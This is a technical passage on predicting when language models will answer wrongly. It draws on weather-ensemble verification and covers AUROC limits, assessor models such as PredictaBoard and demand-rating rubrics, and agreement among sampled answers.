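AUROC has a limit too. Suppose that success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Right answers come more often from easy queries, so the density of p among them is 2p. Among wrong answers it is 2(1 − p), and the chance that a wrong answer comes from a query with a success rate below p is 2p − p². The ideal forecaster's AUROC is therefore:

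∫ 2p(2p − p²) dp from 0 to 1 = 4/3 − 1/2 = 5/6

The general formula is:

highest AUROC = 1/2 + (average gap between the success rates of two random queries) ÷ (4p̄(1 − p̄))

If half the queries have a success rate of 0.6 and half have 0.9, a random pair of queries has a gap of 0.3 half the time and no gap otherwise, so the average gap is 0.15. The limit is then 0.5 + 0.15 ÷ 0.75 = 0.70. The next table compares four subject models that all get 75% of their answers right.

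| Success rates | Highest squared correlation | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 on every query | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 on half, 0.9 on half | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 on half, 1 on half | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| 0 on a quarter, 1 on the rest | 1 | 1 |

An AUROC of 0.68 would be close to the best possible for the second model but poor for the fourth. So to judge a predictor by its AUROC, the reader also needs to know how much the success rates varied in the test. Forecaster B, for example, had an AUROC of 0.78. If its two probabilities, 0.95 and 0.575, were the true success rates, no forecaster could have done better without seeing the answers.

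The limit applies only to forecasts made before the answer exists. A forecaster that reads the answer could in principle reach an AUROC of 1. The limit also rises towards 1 if the subject model gives the same answer every time, because each success rate is then 0 or 1.

### Estimating the limit from repeated runs

Running the subject model several times on each query gives an estimate of the limit. The simplest version uses two independent runs. The correlation across queries between correctness on the first run and on the second estimates Var(p) ÷ (p̄(1 − p̄)), because both runs have the same success rate on a given query and are otherwise independent. For the model with success rates of 0.6 and 0.9, that correlation would be 0.12.

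With more runs, a tester can calculate the share of right answers for each query and see how much this share varies. But it varies more than the true success rates do, because of the luck in each run. Spaeth and Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates*, derived a correction for event probabilities from weather ensembles, which also works here. With m runs per query:

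estimated Var(p) = variance of the shares − average of (share × (1 − share) ÷ (m − 1))

For the same model and ten runs per query, the variance of the shares would be about 0.039. The correction subtracts 0.0165 and leaves the true variance, 0.0225. Without the correction, the highest squared correlation would appear to be 0.21 instead of 0.12.

The limit on AUROC is harder to estimate because it depends on the average gap between success rates, and luck widens the measured gap too. A tester can instead predict each query's result in a new run from its share of correct answers in earlier runs. In this example, one earlier run gives an AUROC of 0.56 and ten give 0.68, while the true limit is 0.70. This method gives a lower bound on the limit, and the bound rises with more runs.

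### Where the luck comes from

The supplement to Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, discusses what prevents perfect prediction of whether a language model will answer a test question correctly. Some of the uncertainty would shrink if the predictor had better information about the question. They count the following sources as irreducible, or as noise that lowers the best achievable score:

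- **Lucky guesses.** A model that knows nothing will get some multiple-choice questions right.
- **Memorised items.** A model may answer a hard question correctly because it saw the question in training.
- **Random sampling.** Reasoning models usually run with a good deal of randomness, and many models give varying answers even at the setting meant to remove it.
- **Sensitivity to phrasing.** Two nearly identical wordings can lead to different answers.
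- **Grading noise.** The automatic graders are good but sometimes mark an answer wrongly. The automatic ratings of each question's difficulty also contain errors.

More information could reduce some of these sources of uncertainty but not others. A forecaster can know that a guess among four options has a one-in-four chance of success, but no one can know in advance whether it will succeed. A forecaster with access to the training data could check for memorisation. Zhou and colleagues' predictor was limited by sensitivity to phrasing because it used ratings of the question, and two similar wordings would usually get the same ratings. A predictor that read the exact words might do better. The limit therefore depends partly on what the forecaster is allowed to know. It also depends on the test, since a tester who repeats each query word for word will measure a different limit from one who rewords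 it each time.

Grading errors can greatly lower a perfect forecaster's AUROC when the subject model is accurate. Take a model whose success rate is 1 on 95% of queries and 0 on the rest, so that a perfect forecaster should have an AUROC of 1. If the grader marks 5% of all answers wrongly, about half of the recorded failures are right answers that the grader rejected, and the perfect forecaster's AUROC falls to 0.75. For a model that is right on 75% of queries, the same grader would lower it only to 0.92. Letting the forecaster see the answer does not help, because the errors are in the recorded grades. Zhou and colleagues argue that their results understate how predictable the models are, partly for this reason.

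### How close simple predictors come

Grimit and Mass generated their 10,000 simulated forecasts with an extended version of Houtekamer's model. Each forecast took four steps:

1. Draw the true spread for the day, as in Houtekamer's model.
2. Draw the centre of the day's distribution from the much wider range of weather that occurs in the long run.
3. Draw the ensemble members from a bell curve with that centre and spread.
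4. Draw the actual weather from the same bell curve.

The ensemble was therefore perfect except for its limited size. The experiments used ensembles of 2 to 50 members and values of β from 0.1 to 0.9. The results below are for 50 members and a β of 0.5. The possible weather was divided into ten equally likely ranges, and a forecast succeeded if the actual weather fell in the range it predicted.

Besides the variance and the share of members in the most popular range (the vote share), they tested the entropy, which also takes account of how the other members divide among the ranges:

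entropy = −Σ f × log₂ f

where f is the share of members in each range. It is zero when every member falls in the same range, and it grows as they scatter. For each of the three measures, Grimit and Mass sorted past forecasts into groups by its value and used the record of each group as the prediction for new forecasts. They compared these predictions with one taken directly from the full ensemble distribution.

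The table shows how much each method improved on a prediction that used only the overall record, where 0 is no improvement and 1 is a perfect prediction. The first column uses the Brier score, and the second uses the continuous ranked probability score, which measures how well a predicted distribution of errors fits the actual error.

| Predictor | Success or failure | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
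| Full ensemble distribution | 0.164 | 0.060 |
| Vote share | 0.103 | 0.012 |
| Entropy | 0.095 | 0.017 |
| Variance | 0.025 | 0.031 |

Even the best predictor removed only about a sixth of the Brier score. With 50 members, it estimates the true distribution fairly well, so 0.164 is probably close to the limit for this simulation. That limit corresponds to a correlation of about 0.40 by the formula for right-or-wrong outcomes. Vote share achieved nearly two thirds of the best predictor's improvement, and variance less than a sixth.

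Variance probably did badly because it does not account for the boundaries between ranges. A forecast can succeed despite a large spread if it is in the middle of a wide range, and it can fail with a small spread if it is next to a boundary. Vote share and entropy reflect the boundaries because they count members on each side. Variance probably did better at predicting the size of the error because that does not depend on the boundaries.

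All the methods worked best when the spread was extreme, as Whitaker and Loughe had argued, and added little on ordinary days. Another weakness of vote share and entropy is that they can take only a few values in a small ensemble. With five members, for example, the largest group can only have from one to five members, so many different situations get the same prediction.

The gap in skill between variance and the full distribution may depend on the details of the test. In the table above, variance had about half the skill of the full distribution at predicting the size of the error. However, *Probabilistic mesoscale forecast error prediction using short-range ensembles*, a University of Washington thesis that also uses a simulated ideal ensemble, reports that error forecasts based on spread are nearly as skillful as those based on the full distribution.

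### When the average spread is right

Weather centres often check an ensemble by comparing its average variance with its average squared error. For a perfect ensemble of n members, the two should satisfy:

mean squared error = ((n + 1) ÷ n) × mean ensemble variance

The extra 1/n accounts for sampling error in the average of n members. If each member has variance σ², the actual weather contributes σ² to the squared error and the ensemble mean contributes σ²/n. The adjustment is 10% for ten members and 2% for fifty.

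An ensemble can pass this test even if it cannot tell calm days from unstable ones. Suppose half the days are calm, with an error variance of 1, and half are unstable, with an error variance of 9. A large ensemble with a variance of 5 every day passes exactly. Forecaster A likewise had a perfect ECE with a constant forecast of 0.80.

Developers of AI weather models use the same comparison, usually as a ratio of spread to error that should be 1. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *GenCast*, describe a Google DeepMind model that turns random noise into a forecast, so different noise produces different ensemble members. Its ratio was usually close to 1. They also made an ensemble from GraphCast, an earlier single-forecast model, by altering its starting state. That ensemble's ratio stayed below 1 even with extra alterations to increase the spread, so it was overconfident. This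 fits the evidence that small differences do not grow properly in many AI weather models.

In *FourCastNet 3*, Bonev, Kurth and colleagues (2025) report ratios approaching 1 for NVIDIA's model, which also takes random noise as an input. They interpret this as a sign that the real weather and the ensemble members are interchangeable. They support the claim with rank histograms, another standard test. For each forecast, they sort the members from lowest to highest and note where the actual weather falls among them. If the weather behaves like one more member, it should fall in every position equally often, and the histogram should be flat. FourCastNet 3's histograms showed that the ensemble was slightly too wide on the first day and then too narrow, but they gradually flattened after that.

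Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are We Misdiagnosing Ensemble Forecast Reliability?*, show that this interpretation is unsafe, because an ensemble with serious faults can pass both tests. For the members to be interchangeable with the real weather, at least three conditions must hold:

- The members and the real weather have the same long-run average.
- They have the same long-run variance.
- The members vary together with each other exactly as much as they vary together with the real weather.

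Dirkson and Buehner proved that the test in effect adds up violations of these conditions:

expected variance − expected squared error = −(difference in averages)² + difference in variances − 2 × difference in covariances

(The variance here includes the adjustment for n.) The total can be zero when the separate terms are not. In one of their simulations, the real weather had a variance of 1 and each member had a variance of 4, so the forecasts exaggerated every departure from normal. The covariance was 3.3 between members and 1.8 between a member and the real weather. The difference in variances was 3 and the difference in covariances was 1.5, so the total was 3 − 2 × 1.5 = 0. The rank histogram was also flat. Yet when the ensemble predicted unusual weather, the outcome was usually among its least extreme members, and the ensemble predicted extreme events far too often. In another simulation,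 the members varied too little, and the ensemble passed both tests while predicting extremes too rarely.

A similar case occurred in the Canadian weather service's 20-member ensemble. Dirkson and Buehner examined its five-day forecasts of the temperature roughly 800 metres above sea level from July to September. Over the southeastern United States, the forecast temperatures usually varied too much, but an excess covariance cancelled this out in the test. After they removed the average bias, the spread appeared essentially perfect, but the ensemble still predicted exceptional warmth too often.

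The test can also lead forecasters to choose the wrong fix. In another simulation, the members again had a variance of 4 and the real weather a variance of 1, but the correlations were all correct. The average ensemble variance was 0.4 and the mean squared error was 1.0, which would normally suggest that the ensemble needed more spread. Adding random noise to the members brings both figures to about 1.0, so the ensemble passes. Halving each member's departure from normal is better, because it brings both figures to about 0.1, and the ensemble then passes with a tenth of the error.

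Dirkson and Buehner propose checking each of the three conditions separately, using correlations for the third. These checks would detect the faults in their examples, but they would not show whether spread identifies the bad days. The expected spread is the same every day in all their simulations, including the reliable ones.

### Testing whether the spread varies usefully

*Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship* separates two questions: whether the spread of an ensemble's forecasts varies enough to make the ensemble worth running, and whether the expected error varies with the spread. A plain correlation between spread and error doesn't separate them, because it can be low either when the ensemble is bad or when the atmosphere is about equally predictable every day.

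Hopson and colleagues propose three measures to replace the plain correlation. One compares it with what a perfect ensemble would achieve:

score = (actual correlation − reference correlation) ÷ (perfect correlation − reference correlation)

Picking one ensemble member at random and treating it as the real weather gives the perfect correlation. For ECMWF's rainfall forecasts over the Brahmaputra basin, at lead times of one to ten days, the actual correlations were between 0.33 and 0.41 and the perfect ones between 0.49 and 0.68. With a reference of zero, the ensemble achieved between about half and three quarters of what was possible, which is much better than it looks from the actual correlations alone.

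The second measure groups forecasts by spread, averages the errors in each group and then calculates the correlation. Averaging removes most of the luck, so a perfect ensemble scores close to 1. The third measure uses a separate rank histogram for each group. An ensemble whose spread is the same every day, apart from small random changes, can have a flat histogram overall even if it is overconfident on some kinds of day and underconfident on others. The separate histograms will show this if the small changes are related to the kind of day.

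That last condition is a weakness, since grouping by a spread that changes only at random reveals nothing. A stronger test compares the ensemble with an alternative that takes little computation. Hopson and colleagues built a statistical model that predicts a larger error when the forecast rainfall is heavier. This model beat the ensemble's spread on the normalised correlation, while on the grouped correlation it was slightly better at short lead times and slightly worse at long ones. So even an ensemble close to its limit may not be worth the computation as a predictor of error.

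### Small ensembles look less reliable than they are

Grouping forecasts by spread introduces a bias when the ensemble is small. With ten members, the measured spread is a noisy estimate of the true one. The days with the highest measured spread include many on which the estimate was too high, so their errors are smaller than expected. Errors are larger than expected on the days with the lowest measured spread, because many of those estimates were too low. For a perfect ensemble, a graph of squared error against ensemble variance should have a slope of 1, but this effect flattens it.

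Spaeth and Roberts demonstrated this with 200,000 simulated forecasts from perfect ensembles of up to 250 members, and derived the slope to expect:

expected slope = variance of the true values ÷ (variance of the true values + variance of the sampling noise)

In Houtekamer's model with a β of 0.3, a perfect ensemble of ten members would have a slope of about 0.58, and one of fifty members would have a slope of about 0.88. The slope is smaller when the true spread varies less.

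They then examined ECMWF's ten-member forecasts of average temperature in the fourth week ahead. The slope differed significantly from the expected one over only about 15% of the globe, so ensemble size alone could explain most of the flattening. Event probabilities showed the same effect. For the chance that the temperature would fall in the middle third of its usual range, the slope was 0.128. The formula gives exactly that slope for a perfectly reliable system with ten members, even though such a low value looks like a serious failure.

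A user still has to act on the small ensemble's probabilities. Spaeth and Roberts compared ten-member ensembles with hundred-member ones for the same middle third, using a smaller set of ECMWF forecasts.

| Members | Range of 90% of stated probabilities | Range of actual frequencies for those probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% to 60% | 27% to 34% |
| 100 | 19% to 41% | 23% to 36% |

The ten-member forecasts differ widely between cases, but most of the difference is noise. The larger ensemble's forecasts are less extreme and carry more information. Repeated runs of an AI system have the same problem. For the model with success rates of 0.6 and 0.9, a query answered correctly in all ten runs has an expected success rate of about 0.89, so a forecast of 1 would be overconfident.

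## Assessor models that predict success from the question

The ideal forecaster in the previous section had access to the true success rate for every query. An assessor estimates that rate from the query and the subject model's earlier results.

Assessors work best when new queries resemble those in the record and vary a lot in difficulty. On a mixture of 20 benchmarks (published sets of test questions), the best assessors reach an AUROC of 0.84. This falls to 0.75 on benchmarks outside the record. Within a single benchmark, most simple assessors do little better than guessing.

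### How an assessor works

Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022), in *Training on the Test Set*, introduced the term. They define an assessor as an estimate of a conditional probability:

R̂(r | π, μ)

Here μ is the query, π is a description of the AI system, and r is the result, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An assessor needs π only if it covers several subject models, because π is constant for a single model. The description might be each model's name or size.

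The assessor can learn from the subject model's test results without compromising the test, because the subject model itself is not changed. Training the subject model on its own test questions would normally be cheating. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues propose that every deployed AI system should come with its own assessor.

Building one takes four steps:

1. **Collect graded answers.** The builder runs the subject model on questions that it did not see in training and marks each answer right or wrong.
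2. **Choose features.** The builder turns each question into a list of numbers, such as word counts or ratings of its difficulty.
3. **Fit a classifier.** A standard algorithm looks for the settings that make the forecasts match the recorded results as closely as possible.
4. **Forecast.** For a new query, the assessor computes the same features and outputs a probability of success. The subject model does not run.

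In symbols, the third step looks for the settings φ that minimise

Σ loss(h_φ(f(p)), z)

where f(p) stands for the features of question p, z is the recorded result and h_φ is the assessor's forecast. If the loss is the squared difference, this amounts to minimising the Brier score on past questions. The US weather service's daily skill predictions followed the same steps, with the previous 60 days as the record.

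The 2025 paper *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* describes a perfect assessor as one whose only error comes from the randomness of the subject model. Real assessors fall short of this because their features omit relevant information, or because the record is too small or too different from the new queries.

### Rejecting queries before the model runs

Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2022) were the first to test the idea on language models, in *Reject Before You Run*. Their task was "data wrangling", which means converting dates, names, units and similar entries into a standard format. They trained a single assessor on results from four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 and 22 Google models.

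A program checked every piece of text in the prompt for 54 simple yes-or-no properties, such as whether it contained an @ sign or began with a digit. The assessor received the results, along with a few facts about the subject model, including its size. It was a random forest, which averages the forecasts of a collection of decision trees that each sort a case by a series of simple tests. One forecast took about 1,450 comparisons, far less computation than running a model with billions of parameters.

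On GPT-3's answers, the assessor had an AUROC of 0.92, almost as high as that of GPT-3's own word probabilities. Zhou and colleagues rejected every query to which the assessor gave less than a 1% chance of success. This removed 5,114 of the 11,118 failures (46%) and only 226 of the 13,707 right answers. The assessor's estimates for these queries were somewhat too low, since about 4% of them would have produced a right answer.

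Part of this success was easy to achieve, because accuracy varied greatly with the number of worked examples in the prompt, which ranged from zero to ten. An assessor could predict many failures just from the prompt having few examples or none. Without the subject model's name or size, the AUROC over all the models was 0.87 instead of about 0.91. The features suited only this kind of task, so the study could not show whether an assessor would work on ordinary questions.

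Zhou and colleagues also describe a problem with testing an assessor that covers several models. If one model's result on a question is in the training data and another's is in the test data, the assessor can learn in training that the question is hard and then get credit for predicting the second model's result. To avoid this, they put all the results for a given question in either the training data or the test data.

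### Predicting a new model from 100 questions

An assessor for a single model goes out of date when the developer replaces that model, and building a new assessor can take thousands of graded answers. In *100 instances is all you need*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024) tried to reduce that number by learning from older models.

They chose about 100 reference questions that the older models had already answered. A "generic" assessor learned to predict a model's success from the query's features and which reference questions the model got right. To use it for a new model, the tester only has to run that model on the reference questions. In many of the best versions, the features measured how similar the query was to each reference question. Such an assessor can learn, for example, that a model that failed the reference questions about probability is likely to fail a new question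 about probability.

The test was fairly demanding because the new models differed substantially from the old ones. In one collection of 22 reasoning datasets, the assessor learned from the results of OpenAI models up to GPT-3.5 and then predicted whether four versions of GPT-4 would succeed. For comparison, Pacchiardi and colleagues also trained assessors on each new model's results on the full training set, which had over 20,000 questions in this collection.

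When the test questions came from the same datasets as the training questions, the full-record assessors always beat the generic assessor, but usually only by a little. The generic assessor nearly always matched or beat two simpler methods, one trained only on the new model's 100 answers and the other only on the older models' answers. Using more than about 100 reference questions didn't improve results further, and choosing them at random worked as well as several more elaborate methods.

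The results were much worse, and every assessor lost accuracy, when the test questions came from kinds of dataset absent from training, such as arithmetic or causal reasoning. Even the full-record assessors did poorly on some of these tests, so the small number of reference questions was not the main problem.

Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest two explanations. The features may not capture what makes a question hard in general, or the models may be too random to predict well. The first seems more likely because they ran the models at the setting that removes most of the randomness. Nearly every success rate should therefore have been close to 0 or 1, and the highest achievable AUROC should have been close to 1.

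### Predicting from the wording alone

Pacchiardi and colleagues published PredictaBoard about five months later to compare assessors on the same data. It holds the results of 41 language models on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. For 38 of the models, it also has results on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems, to test assessors on unfamiliar questions.

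The baseline assessors use only statistics of a question's text. Each assessor turns the text into numbers in one of four ways. The simplest counts short sequences of words. The other three produce embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings or uses. Combining the four methods with three classifiers and 41 subject models gave 492 pairs of a subject model and an assessor.

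Most of these assessors did only slightly better or worse than guessing. The best had an AUROC of about 0.7. No way of representing the text was consistently better than the others, and small language models that Pacchiardi and colleagues trained to read the question and predict success did no better. People may not do much better. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite an online challenge by Nicholas Carlini in which people were only marginally better than random at predicting whether GPT-4 would answer a question correctly.

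PredictaBoard scores the subject model and its assessor as a pair. Scoring the assessor alone would reward pairing it with a model that always fails, since that model is perfectly predictable, while a score for just the model would ignore predictability. The main score is the largest share of queries that a user could accept, starting with those the assessor rates safest, while keeping the error rate among them below a chosen limit.

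For example, Forecasters A and B from the first section each had a subject model that was right on 80 of 100 queries. With a 20% limit on errors, the user can accept every answer with either forecaster. With a 5% limit, Forecaster B's user can accept the 60 queries in the good group, because 57 of them are right, and the score is 60%. Forecaster A gives every query the same probability, so its user has to reject them all and the score is zero. Forecaster C would score the same as B, because the score depends only on the order of the forecasts.

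In the real results, the best pairs did well with a 20% error limit, which was not very hard because the most accurate model already got 75% of the questions right. The acceptable share dropped sharply with a 10% limit. With limits stricter than 5%, it was close to zero for every assessor, so a user with a low tolerance for errors would have to reject almost everything. The ranking of the pairs also changed with the limit, so the best pair for a casual user may not suit a hospital.

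The acceptable shares were even smaller on BIG-Bench Hard, and the pairs that did best there were not the ones that did best on MMLU-Pro. Good results on familiar questions therefore do not reliably predict which assessor will transfer to unfamiliar ones.

### Scoring what a question demands

Embeddings mostly represent a question's topic, but two chemistry questions can differ greatly in difficulty. In their 2026 *Nature* study of general scales, Zhou and colleagues replaced embeddings with ratings of what a question requires.

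They wrote 18 rubrics, each for one kind of demand. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding other people's minds. Five cover knowledge, from everyday facts to the formal sciences. The other two cover atypicality and volume. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in books, in tests or on the internet, and volume reflects how long a competent person would need to finish the task. A nineteenth feature, unguessability, is the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

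Each rubric describes levels from 0 to 5 or above and gives three example questions for every level. The levels are based on human ability and do not depend on how well current AI models do. Roughly, a question is at level 3 if a group of 1,000 people would almost certainly include someone who could answer it, and at level 4 if it would take 10,000.

GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. To check its ratings, five people rated a sample and then settled on a consensus. GPT-4o's average agreement with this consensus was 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect and 0.7 is usually considered good. Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 language models on all the questions and trained a separate random forest for each model, using the 19 features as inputs.

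### One question from ratings to forecast

One of the study's examples is a medical question about a 58-year-old man. GPT-4o gave it the highest rating, 5, for knowledge of the applied sciences, which include medicine. It gave the question a 4 for knowledge of the natural sciences and a 3 each for verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and atypicality. The other 13 ratings were between 0 and 2.

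In a random forest, each tree puts the question through a series of tests, such as whether its applied-science rating is above 3, and groups it with past questions that had the same results. The tree's forecast is the share of those past questions that the subject model answered correctly, and the forest averages the forecasts of all its trees.

That calculation is too long to write out, but Zhou and colleagues also give a formula that needs no trained classifier. First they measure the subject model's ability on each scale, which is the demand level at which it gets half the questions right. (For each level they use only questions on which no other demand is higher.) The formula compares each ability a with the matching demand d:

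σ(a − d) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(a − d)))

This is 0.5 when ability equals demand, and it rises towards 1 as ability exceeds demand. The forecast combines the 18 values with g, the chance of guessing correctly:

forecast = [(Σ σ(a − d)^r + g^r) ÷ 19]^(1/r)

With r = 1, this is an ordinary average. A smaller r gives more weight to the demands the model is least able to meet, and r = 0.25 gave the best AUROC of the three values tried.

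Suppose a model has an ability of 4.3 on every scale. This was the measured ability of Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B in natural-science knowledge, though its other abilities differed. Suppose also that the medical question is open-ended, so g is 0.

| Demand level | Number of scales at that level | σ(4.3 − d) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.57 |
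| 5 | 1 | 0.33 |

With r = 0.25, the 18 values raised to the power r add up to 17.28. Dividing by 19 gives 0.909, and raising that to the fourth power gives a forecast of 0.68.

The formula can never give an open-ended question a forecast above 0.81, however easy the question is, because the guessing term is zero. Another of the study's examples, an easy question about population, has one demand at level 2 and all the others at 0 or 1. On the same assumptions, its forecast is 0.78, only 0.10 higher than the previous example's. The formula can still rank questions fairly well. For LLaMA-3.1-405B, its AUROC was 0.82, against 0.87 for the random forest, but its ECE was 0.13, against 0.01. Forecaster C has the same fault, which a record of past results can correct.

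### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Zhou and colleagues compared the random forest with two assessors that work from the text of the question. One was another random forest, which used GloVe word embeddings. The other was an 8-billion-parameter version of LLaMA that they trained to predict success. They tested all three on a random tenth of the questions at a time, on whole tasks withheld from training, and on whole benchmarks withheld from training. The averages below give more weight to the more accurate subject models.

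| Assessor | Random questions: AUROC (ECE) | Unseen tasks: AUROC (ECE) | Unseen benchmarks: AUROC (ECE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.75 (0.04) |
| Trained LLaMA | 0.84 (0.04) | 0.79 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.12) |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.48 (0.11) |

On random questions, the demand ratings separated right answers from wrong ones no better than the trained LLaMA did, though their probabilities were more accurate. Their main advantage was on unfamiliar questions, where their AUROC was 0.75. That is slightly lower than Forecaster B's 0.78, and B still gave 3 of its 20 failures a 95% chance of success.

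The word embeddings show how misleading a test on familiar questions can be. Their AUROC of 0.81 is well above the best PredictaBoard results, which came from similar methods. This is probably because PredictaBoard's main test used a single benchmark, whereas this one mixed 20 benchmarks of very different difficulty. Such a mixture has the same problem as Roulston's pooled weather data, because an assessor can do well by identifying which benchmark a question comes from and using the subject model's success rate on that benchmark.

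This explanation fits the drop in performance on unseen benchmarks, where the assessor has no past results to draw on. For GPT-4o, the embeddings' AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.40, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Part of this drop may be an artefact of withholding whole benchmarks. Withholding an unusually hard benchmark leaves easier questions for training, so the forecasts of success on the hard benchmark are too high. If the AUROC is calculated over all the withheld benchmarks together, this would push it below 0.5.

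The demand ratings may also benefit from the mixture of benchmarks. For a user who asks only one kind of question, AUROC within each benchmark would be a better guide than AUROC over all 20.

The drop on unseen benchmarks was larger for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer.

| Subject model | Reasoning model? | Random questions | Unseen tasks | Unseen benchmarks |
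|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | No | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | Yes | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| OpenAI o1 | Yes | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Yes | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

Across all 15 models, the AUROC of the demand ratings fell by 0.08 to 0.14 for reasoning models and by 0.03 to 0.09 for the others. Zhou and colleagues give two reasons for the drops. First, many benchmarks have their own mix of demands, so withholding one can leave the assessor with few similar questions to learn from. Second, there were too few extremely hard questions to challenge the best models, which often succeeded even at level 5.

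The shortage of hard questions cannot be the whole explanation, because the random test had the same shortage and o1's AUROC there was 0.85. The first reason seems more important. If it is right, training on a broader set of questions should help. Zhou and colleagues expect that this could bring results on new benchmarks up to those on familiar ones, but they have not yet shown it.

Microsoft, where some of the researchers worked, describes the results more favorably in *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers. The summary reports that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.1-405B. This figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88, which is not the percentage of forecasts that were right. That AUROC also comes from the random test, while GPT-4o's AUROC on unseen tasks was 0.85.

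### How much of the prediction comes from ability?

An objection comes from supplementary tests in which Zhou and colleagues retrained the random forest using only atypicality, unguessability and volume. These roughly measure how unusual, how guessable and how long a question is, and none of them is an ability or a kind of knowledge. The table compares the results with those from several other feature sets.

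| Features | Random questions | Unseen tasks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The 16 ability and knowledge ratings | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| The 6 most useful | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Atypicality, unguessability and volume | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| One overall difficulty rating | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

On random questions, the three features alone achieved about 70% of the full set's advantage over guessing. Much of the main result could therefore come from how test writers build their questions. Zhou and colleagues similarly argue that many benchmark questions are easy because models have seen them before or can guess among the options, or hard because they combine many small tasks.

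The objection is weaker on unseen benchmarks, where the three features achieved less than 60% of the advantage. Leaving them out reduced performance by only 0.01 to 0.02 under any condition, so the ability and knowledge ratings can predict failures without them. The ratings overlap with the three features because long and unusual questions also tend to require more reasoning.

Someone who only wants to avoid wrong answers may not care why a feature works, as long as it keeps working. But unguessability may stop working outside benchmarks. Benchmarks mix multiple-choice and open questions, whereas people rarely give a chatbot four options. If nearly every real query is open-ended, unguessability is nearly the same for all of them and cannot help separate the failures from the successes.

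The last row of the table gives a stronger reason to doubt the value of the detailed rubrics. For this test, GPT-4o rated only each question's difficulty, from 1 to 5. On unseen benchmarks, this rating alone reached an AUROC of 0.70, and the other ratings added only 0.05 on average. The gain varied by subject model and was about 0.10 for GPT-4o and 0.04 for o1. The full set of ratings also helps explain why a model is likely to fail, which a single difficulty rating cannot do.

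### Cost and newer models

Fitting the random forest took 4 seconds on a laptop processor, whereas training the LLaMA assessor for one subject model took 300 hours on a graphics processor. But before the forest can make a forecast, a language model has to rate each new query against the rubrics, which uses up some of the computation saved by not running the subject model. A smaller rater needs less computation. With ratings from a LLaMA model with 8 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.80 on random questions and 0.71 on unseen benchmarks. Ratings from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, worked almost as well as those from GPT-4o.

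The subject models in this evidence are now old. The newest in the demand study, o1 and the smaller models DeepSeek derived from R1, came out around the start of 2025, and the most accurate model in PredictaBoard is a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. Microsoft's summary mentions the later GPT-5, but only for its gains in reasoning. The larger losses for o1 and the other reasoning models are probably the better guide to what to expect from an assessor today, since leading models now usually reason before they answer.

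More capable models also give an assessor fewer failures to learn from. The 16,108 questions include very few good ones above level 5, and o1 already got 84% of the set right. Zhou and colleagues propose adding harder questions and a second set of rubrics for levels 5 to 10, which would apply only to questions that the present rubrics place at the top level.

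## Disagreement among a model's sampled answers

An assessor forecasts failure without running the subject model on the query. A user who can run the model can instead ask it the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. This is the closest counterpart to a weather ensemble. The randomness in the model's sampling corresponds to the ensemble's altered starting states, and the disagreement among the answers corresponds to its spread.

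Disagreement is a useful warning, with an AUROC usually between 0.65 and 0.88 on short factual questions. Its main weakness is that it cannot detect errors the model repeats in every sample, which are common.

### Measuring disagreement

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it assigns a probability to each possible next token. The **token probability** of a whole answer is the product of these:

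P(answer) = P(token 1) × P(token 2, given token 1) × P(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …

If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, its probability is their product, 0.36. Longer answers nearly always have lower probabilities, so researchers often average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. In this example, the average corresponds to a probability of 0.71 per token. This measure needs only one run, but it mixes uncertainty about the meaning with uncertainty about the wording. For example, "Paris" and "It's Paris" split the probability between them even though they are the same answer.

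**Vote share**, which many papers call self-consistency, is the share of samples that give the most common answer:

vote share = samples with the most common answer ÷ all samples

It suits multiple-choice questions and numerical answers. In Grimit and Mass's weather simulation, the equivalent count predicted right-or-wrong outcomes much better than the variance did.

**Semantic entropy** extends the idea to answers in free text. A second language model sorts the samples into groups with the same meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other in the context of the question. The formula is the one that Grimit and Mass applied to weather ensembles:

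semantic entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

where p is the share of samples in each group. If the token probabilities are available, p can be the group's share of the total probability instead.

Suppose the voter from the first section asks ten times for the last day to register. Six answers give 5 October in various wordings, three give 13 October and one gives 19 October. The vote share is 0.6, and the entropy is:

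−(0.6 × log₂ 0.6 + 0.3 × log₂ 0.3 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) = 0.442 + 0.521 + 0.332 ≈ 1.30 bits

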